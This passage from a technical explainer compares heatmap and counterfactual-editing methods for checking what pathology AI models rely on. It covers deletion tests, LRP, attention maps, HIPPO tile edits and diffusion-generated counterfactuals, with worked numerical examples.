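Here $s$ is the score for the class of interest, $A^{c}_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $N$ is the number of positions in the grid. Taking the maximum with 0 discards evidence against the class. The map $M$ is as coarse as the grid, so it looks blurred when software enlarges it to fit the image.

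A gradient can miss a feature that matters. Suppose a model's output rises in step with some feature until both reach 1, and then stays at 1 however strong the feature becomes. On a slide where the feature is 2, a slight change has no effect, so the gradient is 0. Yet without the feature the output would fall to 0. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path from an empty input to the real one. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, apply it to tile embeddings:

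$$\text{IG}(x_{kd})=x_{kd}\int_{0}^{1}\left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{kd}}\right|_{\alpha\mathbf{X}}d\alpha$$

The model is $f$, $\mathbf{X}$ holds all the embeddings of a slide, and $x_{kd}$ is the $d$-th number in the embedding of tile $k$. A tile's score is the sum of its values. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the feature's value of 2 gives 1, the whole output. The result depends on the starting point, which is usually an embedding of zeros, and nobody knows what tissue, if any, that embedding represents.

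Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and shares it out backwards, layer by layer. Each unit in the network passes its share to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

$R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution that unit $j$ received from unit $i$. If a unit with relevance 0.8 received contributions of 3 and 1, it passes back 0.6 and 0.2. Total relevance stays the same at every layer, so the input scores add up to the output. Some versions of the rule ignore negative contributions, and others add a small constant to the denominator to keep the division stable. These choices change the map, so Innani and colleagues ask researchers to report them.

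On whole slides, integrated gradients and LRP often stop at the tile embeddings and leave the foundation model unexplained. The resulting map shows which tiles mattered, but not what mattered inside them.

### Three tiles that show how attention can mislead

Suppose a slide has three tiles and a positive total score means cancer. The final classifier is linear, so the slide's score is the average of the scores the classifier would give each tile, weighted by attention:

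| Tile | Attention weight | Class score | Contribution (weight × score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | +4 | +1.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole slide | 1.0 | | +0.6 |

The model's output is "cancer". An attention map would colour tile 1 most strongly, although tile 1 shifted the score towards "no cancer". The output came from tile 2, which has half as much attention.

Removing tiles confirms this. Without tile 1, the remaining weights rescale to 0.75 and 0.25 and the total rises to +3. Without tile 2, the total drops to about −0.86 and the answer flips. A pathologist who found healthy tissue in the brightest tile might conclude that the model had made a mistake, even though its answer was reasonably based on tile 2.

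Real attention maps have the same defect. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues trained a model to predict homologous recombination deficiency, a DNA-repair fault that can make a tumour vulnerable to certain drugs. On one breast cancer slide, attention and LRP highlighted broadly similar structures, but only LRP separated the tissue that raised the predicted score from the tissue that lowered it.

### What heatmaps have exposed

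The best-known discovery came from ordinary photographs. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin, seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended cues from onlookers. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that similarly relied on an unintended cue. It recognised horses well on a public set of 9,963 photographs, but LRP maps put most of the relevance in certain pictures on the lower left corner, where a small text tag named the source. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed.

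The team then edited the pictures and confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag, as the heatmap had suggested. Removing the tag greatly lowered the classifier's "horse" score, and pasting one onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". A neural network with similarly good test results was almost unaffected by losing the tag, and its heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider.

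Looking through maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped them automatically. Their method, spectral relevance analysis, computes a map for every image of a class and clusters similar maps, and a person then inspects a few examples from each cluster. For the horse classifier, it found four clusters: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, source tags in upright pictures, and source tags in wide pictures. It also showed that the neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding that software had added to make the pictures square. People had missed this fault when they inspected maps for all 20 classes.

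Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, brought the approach to pathology. They trained networks to recognise tumour in H&E images of melanoma, breast cancer and lung cancer, and examined the LRP maps for three kinds of bias. The first was a labelling bias that affected the whole dataset. The team created the second by adding an artificial mark to the images of one class, and the third by leaving dead tissue out of the training images. The map of a single image was enough to reveal either of the first two biases, and maps of a few images containing dead tissue revealed the third. Reducing the labelling bias improved the AUROC by about 5%, which the team calls a trend.

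This is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the mark and withheld the dead tissue themselves, so they knew what to look for. They also measured how well the maps matched a pathologist's annotations of nearly 8,500 cells. Cancer cells had clearly higher relevance than they would in a random map. This result was less reliable in melanoma, partly because of two images where immune cells had moved into the tumour. The comparison assumes that a good model should use every cancer cell, so it measures plausibility more directly than faithfulness.

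Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, extended the search to models that learn without diagnostic labels, as many pathology foundation models do. They found that a pretrained model treated chest X-rays as similar partly because the images carried similar text annotations. A COVID-19 detector built on that model could inherit the fault, and its developer might never have seen the data that caused it.

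### Maps that hardly depend on the model

A heatmap should change if the model changes. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and recomputed the map each time. They also retrained networks on shuffled labels, so there was no real link between image and label to learn. A map that looks the same afterwards cannot explain what the network learned.

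Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomisation test, but guided backpropagation, a popular method known for crisp pictures, did not. Its maps barely changed when the upper layers were randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without a trained model. On an H&E slide, such a filter would outline cell nuclei, which is what a pathologist hopes to see highlighted.

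Passing this check shows only that the map depends on the model's weights in some way. Innani and colleagues recommend the check for Grad-CAM maps in pathology, along with tests of whether the highlighted regions affect the model's output.

Developers usually do not know what shortcut a model might have learned. In a later study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained models on images with planted cues and tested whether explanations would reveal the cue to someone who did not suspect it. They found the explanations ineffective, especially when the cue, such as a blurred background, was not a visible object. Heatmaps also sometimes suggested that a model depended on a spurious cue when it did not.

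The two sets of findings are compatible. A source tag is small and sits away from the horse, so a heatmap that highlights it immediately looks wrong. A stain tint covers the entire slide, so a map of locations cannot show it. Correlated tumour features are just as hard to tell apart, because a model that predicts BRAF mutations by detecting microsatellite instability would highlight tumour, as would a model that detected the mutation itself. Heatmaps are therefore best at finding compact artefacts outside the tissue of interest, and worst at finding the hospital signatures and co-occurring mutations that cause much of the trouble in pathology AI.

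### The deletion test

A direct way to check a heatmap's faithfulness is to remove the tiles it ranks highest and see whether the output falls. The usual score is the mean drop in output:

$$D=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{m=0}^{L}\big(f(\mathbf{X}_0)-f(\mathbf{X}_m)\big)$$

$\mathbf{X}_0$ is the full slide, $\mathbf{X}_m$ is what remains after $m$ rounds of removal, and $L$ is the number of rounds. The sum includes the starting point, where the drop is 0. Suppose a model gives a slide a cancer score of 0.9:

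| Order of removal | Full slide | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Mean drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked tiles first | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Random tiles | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.0875 |

The drops in the first row are 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, which average 0.5. In the second row they are 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, which average 0.0875. The comparison with random removal is essential because the output may fall no matter what is removed.

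Attention gives a bad ranking of the tiles in the three-tile slide. Removing them in order of attention takes the score from 0.6 to 3 and then to 0, a mean drop of −0.6. Removing them in order of contribution takes it from 0.6 to −0.86 and then to −1, a mean drop of about 1.02.

In a variant of this test, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues divide the tiles into 100 equal groups and remove them in two runs, one starting from the top of the ranking and the other from the bottom. Their score, the symmetric relevance gain, is the average output when the least relevant tiles go first minus the average output when the most relevant go first. In the example above, the average for top-first removal is 0.4. If bottom-first removal gave 0.9, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.75, its average would be 0.85 and the gain would be 0.45. A random ranking would have a gain of about 0, since its top and bottom are interchangeable.

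Deleting part of a tissue image can leave a black square unlike anything in the training data, and the model may react to the square rather than to the loss of tissue. One remedy, known as remove and retrain, is to train a new model on the altered images, which takes a lot of compute. Another is to make realistic edits instead of deleting anything. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that multiple-instance models avoid the problem because they already accept slides with any number of tiles. That is reasonable for the first few rounds of deletion, but by the last rounds the model may be scoring a slide that consists entirely of fat, which is unlikely to have appeared in training.

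Redundant evidence can also distort the result. If a slide contains two separate tumours and either is enough for a score of 0.9, removing one leaves the score unchanged, even though the map correctly highlighted it. A good deletion score shows only that the map is faithful, not that the model used a right reason.

### Which maps were faithful in the 2026 comparison

In March 2026, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues ran this test in 60 settings, extending xMIL, their earlier framework for explaining multiple-instance models. They used each of ten datasets with two foundation models, UNI2 and Virchow2, and three designs for combining tiles: standard attention, a transformer, and Mamba, which processes the tiles as a sequence. Four datasets involved classification, such as finding metastases in lymph nodes or predicting TP53 mutations in lung cancer, two involved predicting a quantity, and four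 involved survival.

The comparison covered six methods and a random map. One very simple method, called Single, gives the model one tile at a time, as if that tile were the whole slide, and uses the output as the tile's score. For every slide, the team ranked the seven maps from 1 (most faithful) to 7.

| Method | How it scores a tile | Separates evidence for and against? | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
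| Single | Output for that tile alone | Often not | 1.8 |
| LRP | Relevance passed back from the output | Yes | 2.1 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient averaged along a path, times the embedding | Yes | 2.8 |
| Gradient × input | Gradient at the real input, times the embedding | Yes | 4.4 to 5.9 |
| Attention | Attention weight | No | 4.4 to 5.9 |
| Squared gradients | Size of the gradient | No | 4.4 to 5.9 |

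The study gives a combined range of 4.4 to 5.9 for the last three methods. They were far behind the top three and fell in the same statistical group as the random map. Attention, the most common heatmap in this field, was almost always much less faithful than the top three. It did somewhat better at classification than at predicting quantities or survival.

The best heatmap method depended mainly on the model's design. Single did best with standard attention and Mamba, and LRP did best with transformers. This makes sense because a transformer's output depends on how tiles relate to one another, and Single tests each tile alone. Single could also overrate a tile that produces a high output alone but receives so little attention on the real slide that it hardly matters there. Single may have had a slight advantage in this comparison, though, since both it and the deletion test change which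 tiles the model receives.

The study is a preprint, and its authors are not neutral. Two co-founded the pathology company Aignostics, and a third works there. One of the founders, Klaus-Robert Müller, also co-authored both earlier LRP studies. The study still ranked a rival method above LRP overall.

A heatmap can also be faithful to a poor model. The AUROC for predicting TP53 mutations in lung cancer was only 0.62 to 0.71, and a faithful heatmap of such a model shows how it reaches answers that are often wrong.

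### A check against measured gene expression

The deletion test compares a heatmap with the model, but Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues also compared heatmaps with biology. They used spatial transcriptomics, a laboratory technique that measures gene activity at many points across a tissue section. They divided four breast cancer slides with these measurements into regions of up to 10 by 10 tiles, then trained a transformer to predict a gene's total activity in each region without giving it the values for individual points. If the transformer had learned where the gene is active, its heatmap should match the point-by-point measurements.

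The team trained on three slides and tested on the fourth, rotating through all four. For FASN, a gene involved in making fat, maps from Single, LRP and integrated gradients correlated with the measurements at 0.54 to 0.78 on three of the four slides. On the remaining slide, Single and integrated gradients did moderately well, but LRP did not. Correlations were weaker for ERBB2, the gene that encodes the HER2 receptor, at 0.37 to 0.64 on two slides, 0.29 to 0.35 on another, and about 0.15 on the last. Attention maps consistently matched the measurements less well for both genes.

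Four slides and two genes are enough to show that the idea can work, and the team claims no more than that. The team also picked genes for which it could train a good model. Tumour cells may express a gene more than the surrounding tissue does, in which case a map that merely separated tumour from normal tissue would also correlate with the measurements. Comparing the map with the measurements only within tumour areas would be a harder test.

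### Several routes to the same HPV prediction

Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes some head and neck cancers, and infection affects prognosis and treatment. Pathologists recognise some signs of infection on H&E slides, including small tumour cells with dark nuclei and many immune cells within the tumour, but they confirm it with a protein stain or a molecular test. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues examined a transformer that predicted HPV status with an AUROC of 0.90, using a dataset with only about 40 positive cases.

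The researchers measured what the heatmaps highlighted rather than judging them by eye. They took the 10% of tiles with the highest LRP scores on each HPV-positive slide. One program identified the type of every cell in those tiles, and another determined whether the tiles lay in the tumour, at its border or outside it. The researchers then clustered the slides by these cell counts, which produced four groups and one outlier.

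In one group, immune cells within the tumour made up about 44% of the cells in the highlighted tiles. This is a known sign of HPV, and a pathologist confirmed it on the slides.

Another group of slides, all from tonsils, had many highlighted immune cells outside the tumour. HPV-related cancers often arise in tonsils, which are full of immune cells whether or not a tumour is present. The model may therefore have detected tonsil tissue and used it to predict HPV. That would be a shortcut, much like using the hospital. It would help across all head and neck cancers, but not in distinguishing HPV-positive tonsil cancers from HPV-negative ones. Measuring the AUROC among tonsil cancers alone would be a sensible next step.

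In the group that differed most from these, tumour cells dominated the highlighted tiles, at about 74%, and there were few immune cells. The model classified many of the slides in this group correctly. On five of them, the pathologist found no typical sign of HPV and saw features more usual in HPV-negative tumours. The researchers suggest that the model may have detected a pattern unknown to pathologists. It may equally have detected another shortcut, and the heatmap cannot show which. The fourth group had no clear profile.

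The AUROC of 0.90 therefore reflects predictions based on at least one right reason, one probable shortcut and one reason whose validity is still an open question. Averaging all the heatmaps would have hidden these differences.

### Most evaluation is still by eye

Few studies test their maps this way. Innani and colleagues surveyed more than 100 studies of explanation methods in pathology and concluded that researchers currently evaluate these methods by looking at heatmaps, with little quantitative validation. Their review is narrative, so this conclusion is an expert judgement rather than a count.

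*Towards Cellular-Scale Interpretability in Pathology Foundation Models for Biomarker Assessment* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CytoMap, a heatmap method that highlights small groups of cells. Eight pathologists compared CytoMap, Grad-CAM and an ordinary attention map by eye on 25 cases, ranking them by biological relevance without knowing which was which. Senior pathologists ranked CytoMap first 86% of the time, and junior pathologists did so 97% of the time.

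CytoMap is itself an attention map. The software smooths the weights, removes the low ones and overlays the rest on the tissue. These steps make the map tidier but don't make it represent the model's computation more accurately, and the pathologists may have preferred it partly because it was tidier. Their ranking measures plausibility, so a deletion test would still be needed to measure faithfulness.

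In the same study, pathologists reviewed cases in which the model had wrongly predicted HER2 status. The map highlighted a mixture of tumour and background in 46% of these errors, tissue that was not tumour in 39%, and the tumour itself in the remaining 15%. A doctor who trusted predictions whenever the map fell on tumour would have accepted that last group of errors.

Innani and colleagues recommend using at least one gradient method and one that alters the input, and reporting where the methods disagree. For everyday hospital use, though, they suggest testing thoroughly during development and then showing the pathologist fast maps, such as attention or Grad-CAM. The xMIL results weigh against using attention maps this way, because the pathologist would see a less faithful map than the one the developers had validated. Single may be fast enough to avoid this compromise, because it reuses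 the tile embeddings and runs only the small final part of the model on each tile.

### Using heatmaps to train the model

If an explanation can show that a model uses the wrong region, training can penalise the model for using it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) proposed this in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Someone marks the parts of each training image that should not matter, and training then minimises

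$$L=-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat{y}_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if image $n$ belongs to class $k$ and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability. In the second term, which is new, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if someone has marked pixel $d$ of image $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so the term grows when a slight change to a marked pixel would change the prediction. The last term keeps the model's parameters $\theta_i$ small. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weights of the second and last terms. With $\lambda_1=10$, a single marked pixel with a gradient of 0.5 adds 2.5 to the total.

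In one experiment, the team added a grey square to a corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. The square's shade corresponded to the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network learned the shade and did badly on the test. A network trained with the penalty on the squares learned the digits instead.

The method works only for shortcuts that someone has already found and can outline. Pen marks and empty glass can be outlined, but a laboratory can more easily remove those tiles before training. Stain colour can't be outlined separately from the tissue that the model needs. The same is true of tumour grade, or of microsatellite instability in a model meant to detect BRAF. Where no annotations exist, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of models, each penalised for using the regions that earlier ones relied on. An expert would then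 choose among the models, but would again be judging by plausibility.

The penalty also shares the weakness of the gradients it relies on. A model can depend on a marked region and still have a gradient near 0 there, as in the example of the output that levels off at 1. Training would push the model towards such solutions as readily as towards ones that ignore the region, because both reduce the penalty. A gradient map would show almost nothing in the marked region in either case, so a developer who trains with this penalty needs a different test, such as altering the region, to check whether it worked.

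## Changing the slide to see what changes the answer

Altering a region of the slide and running the model again is an intervention, which gives more direct evidence of what the model uses than a pattern in its outputs does. Suppose a model that predicts microsatellite instability (MSI) gives an average score of 0.7 to bowel cancers with many immune cells and 0.3 to those with few. The model may be responding to the immune cells, or it may be ignoring them and responding to mucin, which is common in the same tumours. Patients with only one of the two features would show which it is, but such patients can be rare, as with BRAF mutations and MSI.

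An intervention creates the missing case artificially. The researcher changes one feature of a slide, holds the rest fixed and calculates f(edited) − f(original), the change in the model's output. Almost any edit can disturb a model a little, so the researcher also makes a control edit of the same size to something that should not matter. The effect of the feature is the difference between the two changes:

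$$E=\big[f(x_{\text{edited}})-f(x)\big]-\big[f(x_{\text{control}})-f(x)\big]=f(x_{\text{edited}})-f(x_{\text{control}})$$

If removing the immune-cell tiles lowers a score from 0.70 to 0.62, but removing the same number of other tiles lowers it to 0.63, the immune cells account for only 0.01 of the drop. The first result alone would make the model seem to depend on them.

### Covering or blurring part of the image

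The simplest method is to cover part of the image with a plain square, run the model again, move the square and repeat. A variant covers many random areas at once and averages the results. Innani and colleagues say this can take thousands of runs per slide. Neither method requires access to the model's internal workings, so a hospital could use either to test a commercial product.

As in the deletion test, the model may react to the square itself. Suppose a slide scores 0.9 for cancer. A grey square over the tumour lowers the score to 0.3, and a grey square of the same size over healthy tissue lowers it to 0.5. So 0.4 of the 0.6 drop from covering the tumour may come from the square rather than from losing the tumour.

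The control is imperfect too, since a grey square stands out differently against dark tumour and pale connective tissue. Blurring looks less artificial. It removes nuclear detail but keeps the overall colour, which helps to separate their effects on the model's answer. But real scans also have blurred areas, and a model may have learned to associate blur with a particular scanner.

### Adding and removing whole tiles

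Multiple-instance models let researchers remove whole tiles from a slide without leaving a hole. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduces HIPPO, a method that uses this property. HIPPO removes tiles to test whether a kind of tissue is necessary for an answer, and adds them to other slides to test whether it is sufficient. It can also search for important tiles without a starting hypothesis. It tries removing each tile in turn, permanently removes the one whose loss changes the output most in the chosen direction, and repeats the process with the rest.

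The team tested models that detect breast cancer metastases in the Camelyon16 lymph-node slides. The best model, built on the foundation model UNI, classified all 129 test slides correctly. The team then used pathologists' tumour outlines to remove every tile that touched tumour from the 49 positive slides. The UNI model still called 27% of these slides positive, including 41% of those that had contained large metastases. Four of the other five models called between 8% and 14% of the edited slides positive.

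Removing about 1 mm of surrounding tissue along with the tumour reduced the UNI model's figure from 27% to 12%, so the model was probably using that tissue. To test whether the tissue alone could produce a positive result, the team added rings of it, without any tumour, to 80 normal slides. On average, rings from 10 of the 49 positive slides made the UNI model report a metastasis.

Small tumours gave a different result. The team added one tumour tile, 128 micrometres across, to each of the 80 normal slides. The UNI model missed it in 33 of them, and three other models found it in all 80. This doesn't show that those three are better at finding small tumours, because the tile came from one patient and happened to suit some models. When the team added complete small metastases to normal slides instead, one of the three, built on RetCCL, missed 60% of cases, whereas the UNI model missed 4%.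 More worryingly, when the team searched for the worst case, they could add up to 1.5 mm² of tumour, about 90 tiles, to some slides before a model reported a metastasis.

HIPPO also exposed a planted shortcut. The team pasted blue squares, imitating a pathologist's pen marks, into every negative slide and trained a new model. The model scored perfectly on test slides with the same marks, and its attention maps highlighted the metastases. Yet removing the metastases did not change its predictions. The model recognised positive slides by the absence of blue squares, which a heatmap of a positive slide cannot highlight. Removing the tumour showed only that the model did not rely on it. To identify the blue squares as the shortcut, someone would have to think of a further edit, such as adding one to a positive slide.

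### What else comes with a transplanted tile

Adding a tile from another patient also adds its stain colour and everything else in it. This matters in Camelyon16, where slides from the two hospitals differ visibly in colour. It also complicates HIPPO's results for survival models. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues took tiles rich in lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, from patients with low predicted risk and added them to slides from high-risk patients. The average predicted risk, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.37 to 0.20 in breast cancer and from 0.60 to 0.25 in melanoma. Lymphocytes within a tumour are a well-established sign of a better outcome, so the models seem to have learned a real prognostic sign.

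In another experiment, the team copied each melanoma patient's own lymphocyte tiles instead. Adding 100 copies of each tile lowered the predicted risk by only about 21%, whereas the transplanted tiles lowered it by more than half. The high-risk patients may have had few lymphocytes to copy, or the donor tiles may have lowered the predicted risk through some other feature of low-risk slides. Adding lymphocyte-free tiles from the same donors would be a suitable control.

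The opposite edit, removing lymphocytes from low-risk breast slides, raised the predicted risk by 179%, but only from 0.002 to 0.005.

HIPPO cannot edit anything smaller than a tile, so removing a tile that contains tumour, lymphocytes and a fold removes all three. It also works only with models that do not use the tiles' positions on the slide.

### Generating an altered image

A generative model can change the tissue inside a tile. Early work in pathology used generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. In *Deep learning generates synthetic cancer histology for explainability and education*, Dolezal, Wolk and colleagues (2023) trained such a network to produce tissue of a chosen tumour class. Given the same random numbers but two different classes, the network produces two similar synthetic tiles that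 differ mainly in the features associated with each class. The team used these pairs to show which visible features are associated with molecular subtypes, and to teach trainee pathologists.

Newer methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images step by step and can preserve more of a real tile while changing part of it. One is MoPaDi, which Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, applied to several cancers. It works as follows:

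1. An encoder turns a tile into 512 numbers, $\mathbf{z}$, from which a diffusion model can rebuild the tile almost exactly.
2. A classifier learns to predict the label from these numbers.
3. Its gradient gives the direction $\mathbf{d}$ in which the score for the opposite class rises fastest.
4. The software moves the numbers in that direction, $\hat{\mathbf{z}}=\mathbf{z}+\alpha\cdot 512\cdot\mathbf{d}$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.
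5. The diffusion model turns $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$ back into an image, and the classifier scores it.

A counterfactual image is a version of a tile edited so that the classifier would label it differently. The team tried this with a classifier for microsatellite instability (MSI) in bowel cancer. Three pathologists compared 52 original tiles with their edited versions. When the edits pushed a tile towards MSI, glands disappeared, the tumour grew in solid sheets and mucin increased. Cell-counting software also found more immune cells. All of these are known signs of MSI.

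Most edited tiles changed class, but this is weak evidence because the team had increased $\alpha$ until they did. The predictions of three classifiers built on other foundation models also shifted in the intended direction, which is stronger evidence. However, the classifiers were trained on the same patients, so they could share a shortcut.

Many edited tiles had also changed colour in ways that resembled differences between hospitals. To measure how much this mattered, Žigutytė and colleagues made two hybrids of each pair, one with the original tissue in the new stain and one with the new tissue in the original stain. They credited the stain with the average of its effect on the original tissue and its effect on the new tissue:

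$$\varphi_{\text{stain}}=\tfrac12\big[f(x_{\text{stain}})-f(x)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(x_{\text{both}})-f(x_{\text{tissue}})\big]$$

Suppose the raw score is −4 for the original, −3.2 with only the stain changed, 2.8 with only the tissue changed and 4 with both changed. Changing the stain adds 0.8 with the original tissue and 1.2 with the changed tissue, so its share of the 8-point rise is the average, 1. The tissue accounts for the other 7. In the real tiles, the median rise towards MSI was 8.9, with median contributions of 7.4 from the tissue and 1.1 from the stain (medians need not add up). Software cannot separate stain from tissue perfectly, so these figures are approximate.

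The model was also mediocre. Its AUROC was 0.73, and it fell to 0.67 on frozen tissue from another collection. The edits show what this model responds to, but a better MSI model might respond to something else.

### Features that change together

MoPaDi changes whatever raises the score, and in the MSI tiles it changed glands, mucin and immune cells at once. The pictures cannot show which of these the classifier relied on. The classifier might respond only to the loss of glands, while the generator adds mucin because the two usually occur together in its training images. For the same reason, edits guided by a BRAF model that detects only MSI would be full of MSI features, and a pathologist could easily accept them as signs of a BRAF mutation.

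The features an edit leaves unchanged can be more informative than the ones it changes. When Žigutytė and colleagues edited images of squamous lung cancers until the classifier labeled them adenocarcinomas, some tiles still had squamous features that are unusual in adenocarcinoma. A pathologist would have noticed those features, but the classifier's label changed even though they remained.

In *SCALE*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) extended generated edits from single tiles to whole slides. They edited the tiles with the most attention and, as a control, the same number of tiles chosen at random. Editing the high-attention tiles moved the prediction at least as far as editing random ones in all nine kinds of edit they tried, such as normal to cancerous colon. The amount of editing needed varied widely. For colon, changing about 6% of the tissue tiles raised the probability of cancer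 close to 1. To make an HPV-negative head and neck cancer look positive, they had to change half the tiles before the probability of HPV passed 0.5, and changing all of them raised it to only about 0.7.

Qin and colleagues also tried to change one learned feature of a tile at a time, but this often altered other things or left visible artefacts. SCALE therefore moves the tile towards a typical example of the target pattern, which produces better-looking images but makes the edit less specific.

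### Asking experts what the edits changed

Someone still has to describe how the edited image differs from the original. In the MSI study, pathologists ticked features on a prepared list, so they could report only what the researchers had thought to include.

Expert description is central to the method DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2025) used in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*. They examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless skin lesions that resemble it. A generative model altered images of lesions to change each classifier's prediction, and dermatologists named what differed between the versions. Some differences were in the lesion's pigment pattern, which dermatologists use themselves. Others were in the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the picture, which should not affect the diagnosis.

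A named difference between the images may not be what changed the classifier's answer, since the generator may have changed something else along with it. Researchers can test the colour balance by shifting it alone with ordinary software and running the classifier again, but the pigment pattern is harder to change.

### CPathOGen starts from the requested change

*CPathOGen* (Singhal and Rai, 2026) starts with a requested change in the tissue and tests how it affects the prediction, whereas MoPaDi starts with a target prediction and shows what changes in the image.

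Its diffusion model learned from about 1.4 million tiles of breast cancer from 1,114 TCGA patients. Software first located the nuclei in each tile and classified the cells, producing a map of five kinds of cell and 16 numbers for the size, shape, texture and colour of the nuclei. The diffusion model learned to generate a tile that matches the map and numbers. To make a pair, the researchers generate a tile, change one setting and generate it again from the same random noise. Both tiles are synthetic, so flaws common to the two should largely cancel out.

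To check that the change happened, the researchers then had three cell-detection programs count the cells in 1,000 tiles. The counts correlated with the requested numbers at 0.91 to 0.95. The correlation was lower for individual cell types, at 0.61 with one program and 0.53 with another. Nuclear size and colour followed the settings almost perfectly when the researchers varied them one at a time. Solidity, which measures how smooth a nucleus's outline is, followed them less reliably, with a correlation of 0.9 for two programs and 0.5 for the third.

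Singhal and Rai tested three models that assign a tile to one of four breast cancer subtypes, which laboratories normally determine from gene activity. Two use the pathology foundation models CTransPath and UNI2-h, and the third uses ResNet-50, a general-purpose image network. They measured each model's response to an edit as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the four probabilities. If the probabilities go from 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the distance is 0.2 and the predicted subtype flips. The table gives the mean distance and the share of edits that flipped the predicted subtype.

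| Change to the tile | ResNet-50 | CTransPath | UNI2-h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger or smaller nuclei | 0.165 / 36% | 0.188 / 32% | 0.260 / 36% |
| More or less irregular nuclei | 0.176 / 40% | 0.185 / 31% | 0.232 / 34% |
| Number of immune cells | 0.167 / 35% | 0.199 / 30% | 0.257 / 36% |
| Mixing of immune and tumour cells | 0.113 / 25% | 0.119 / 20% | 0.158 / 24% |
| Stain brightness | 0.169 / 39% | 0.218 / 37% | 0.246 / 35% |
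| Rotation of the image | 0.120 / 29% | 0.085 / 15% | 0.109 / 15% |

The last two rows are controls, because neither brightness nor rotation should affect the subtype. Changing the brightness flipped the predicted subtype in more than a third of cases in all three models, including UNI2-h, the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.87. It also affected CTransPath more than any change to the tissue did. These flips are for single tiles, and a patient's result averages many tiles, so the predicted subtype would change for fewer patients.

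Singhal and Rai divide each model's average response to the four tissue changes by its average response to the two controls, rotation and stain brightness. They interpret the resulting ratios of 1.07, 1.14 and 1.28 as greater sensitivity to biology than to nuisance. But the ratios exceed 1 only because the controls include rotation. Dividing by the response to brightness alone gives 0.92, 0.79 and 0.92, so all three models were less sensitive to the average tissue change than to the change in brightness.

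For overall survival, the researchers tested four models, replacing one of the 16 tiles representing each patient. Changing the number of immune cells had the largest effect in every model. It shifted the predicted chance of surviving five years by an average of 2.0 percentage points in PathLUPI, a ready-made survival model, and by 0.6 to 1.2 points in the others. PathLUPI also had the highest ratio of biology to nuisance, at 1.76, but it ranked patients by survival less well than two of the other three models. The distance has no sign, so these figures don't show whether more immune cells raised or lowered the predicted survival, and a model that had learned the relationship backwards would score just as well.

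The edits also differ in size. Singhal and Rai change nuclei and brightness by one or two standard deviations but change immune cells by editing the map, and the two kinds of edit have no common unit. A larger response to immune cells may partly reflect a larger edit. One remedy is to plot the response against the size of each edit, using the range found in real patients. Singhal and Rai acknowledge that features outside CPathOGen's settings may still change unnoticed, and they have not yet asked pathologists to review the images.

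### A response does not make a feature valid

Editing a slide can show that a feature drives the model's output, but showing that the feature is linked to the disease takes evidence from patients. It is unclear, for example, whether the UNI model's use of tissue around metastases reflects such a link. A metastasis may change the tissue next to it, so the link could be real and even useful. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues also consider it possible that the model learned a poor boundary between tumour and normal tissue. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing the model on lymph nodes in which similar changes have another cause, such as inflammation. If the model classifies those nodes as cancerous, it is using the surrounding tissue as a shortcut.

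Nuclear size raises a similar problem. A subtype model that responds to larger nuclei may be estimating the tumour's grade, as mutation models can, and even an edit that changed only nuclear size couldn't rule this out. The result would still give researchers a reason to compare patients within each grade.

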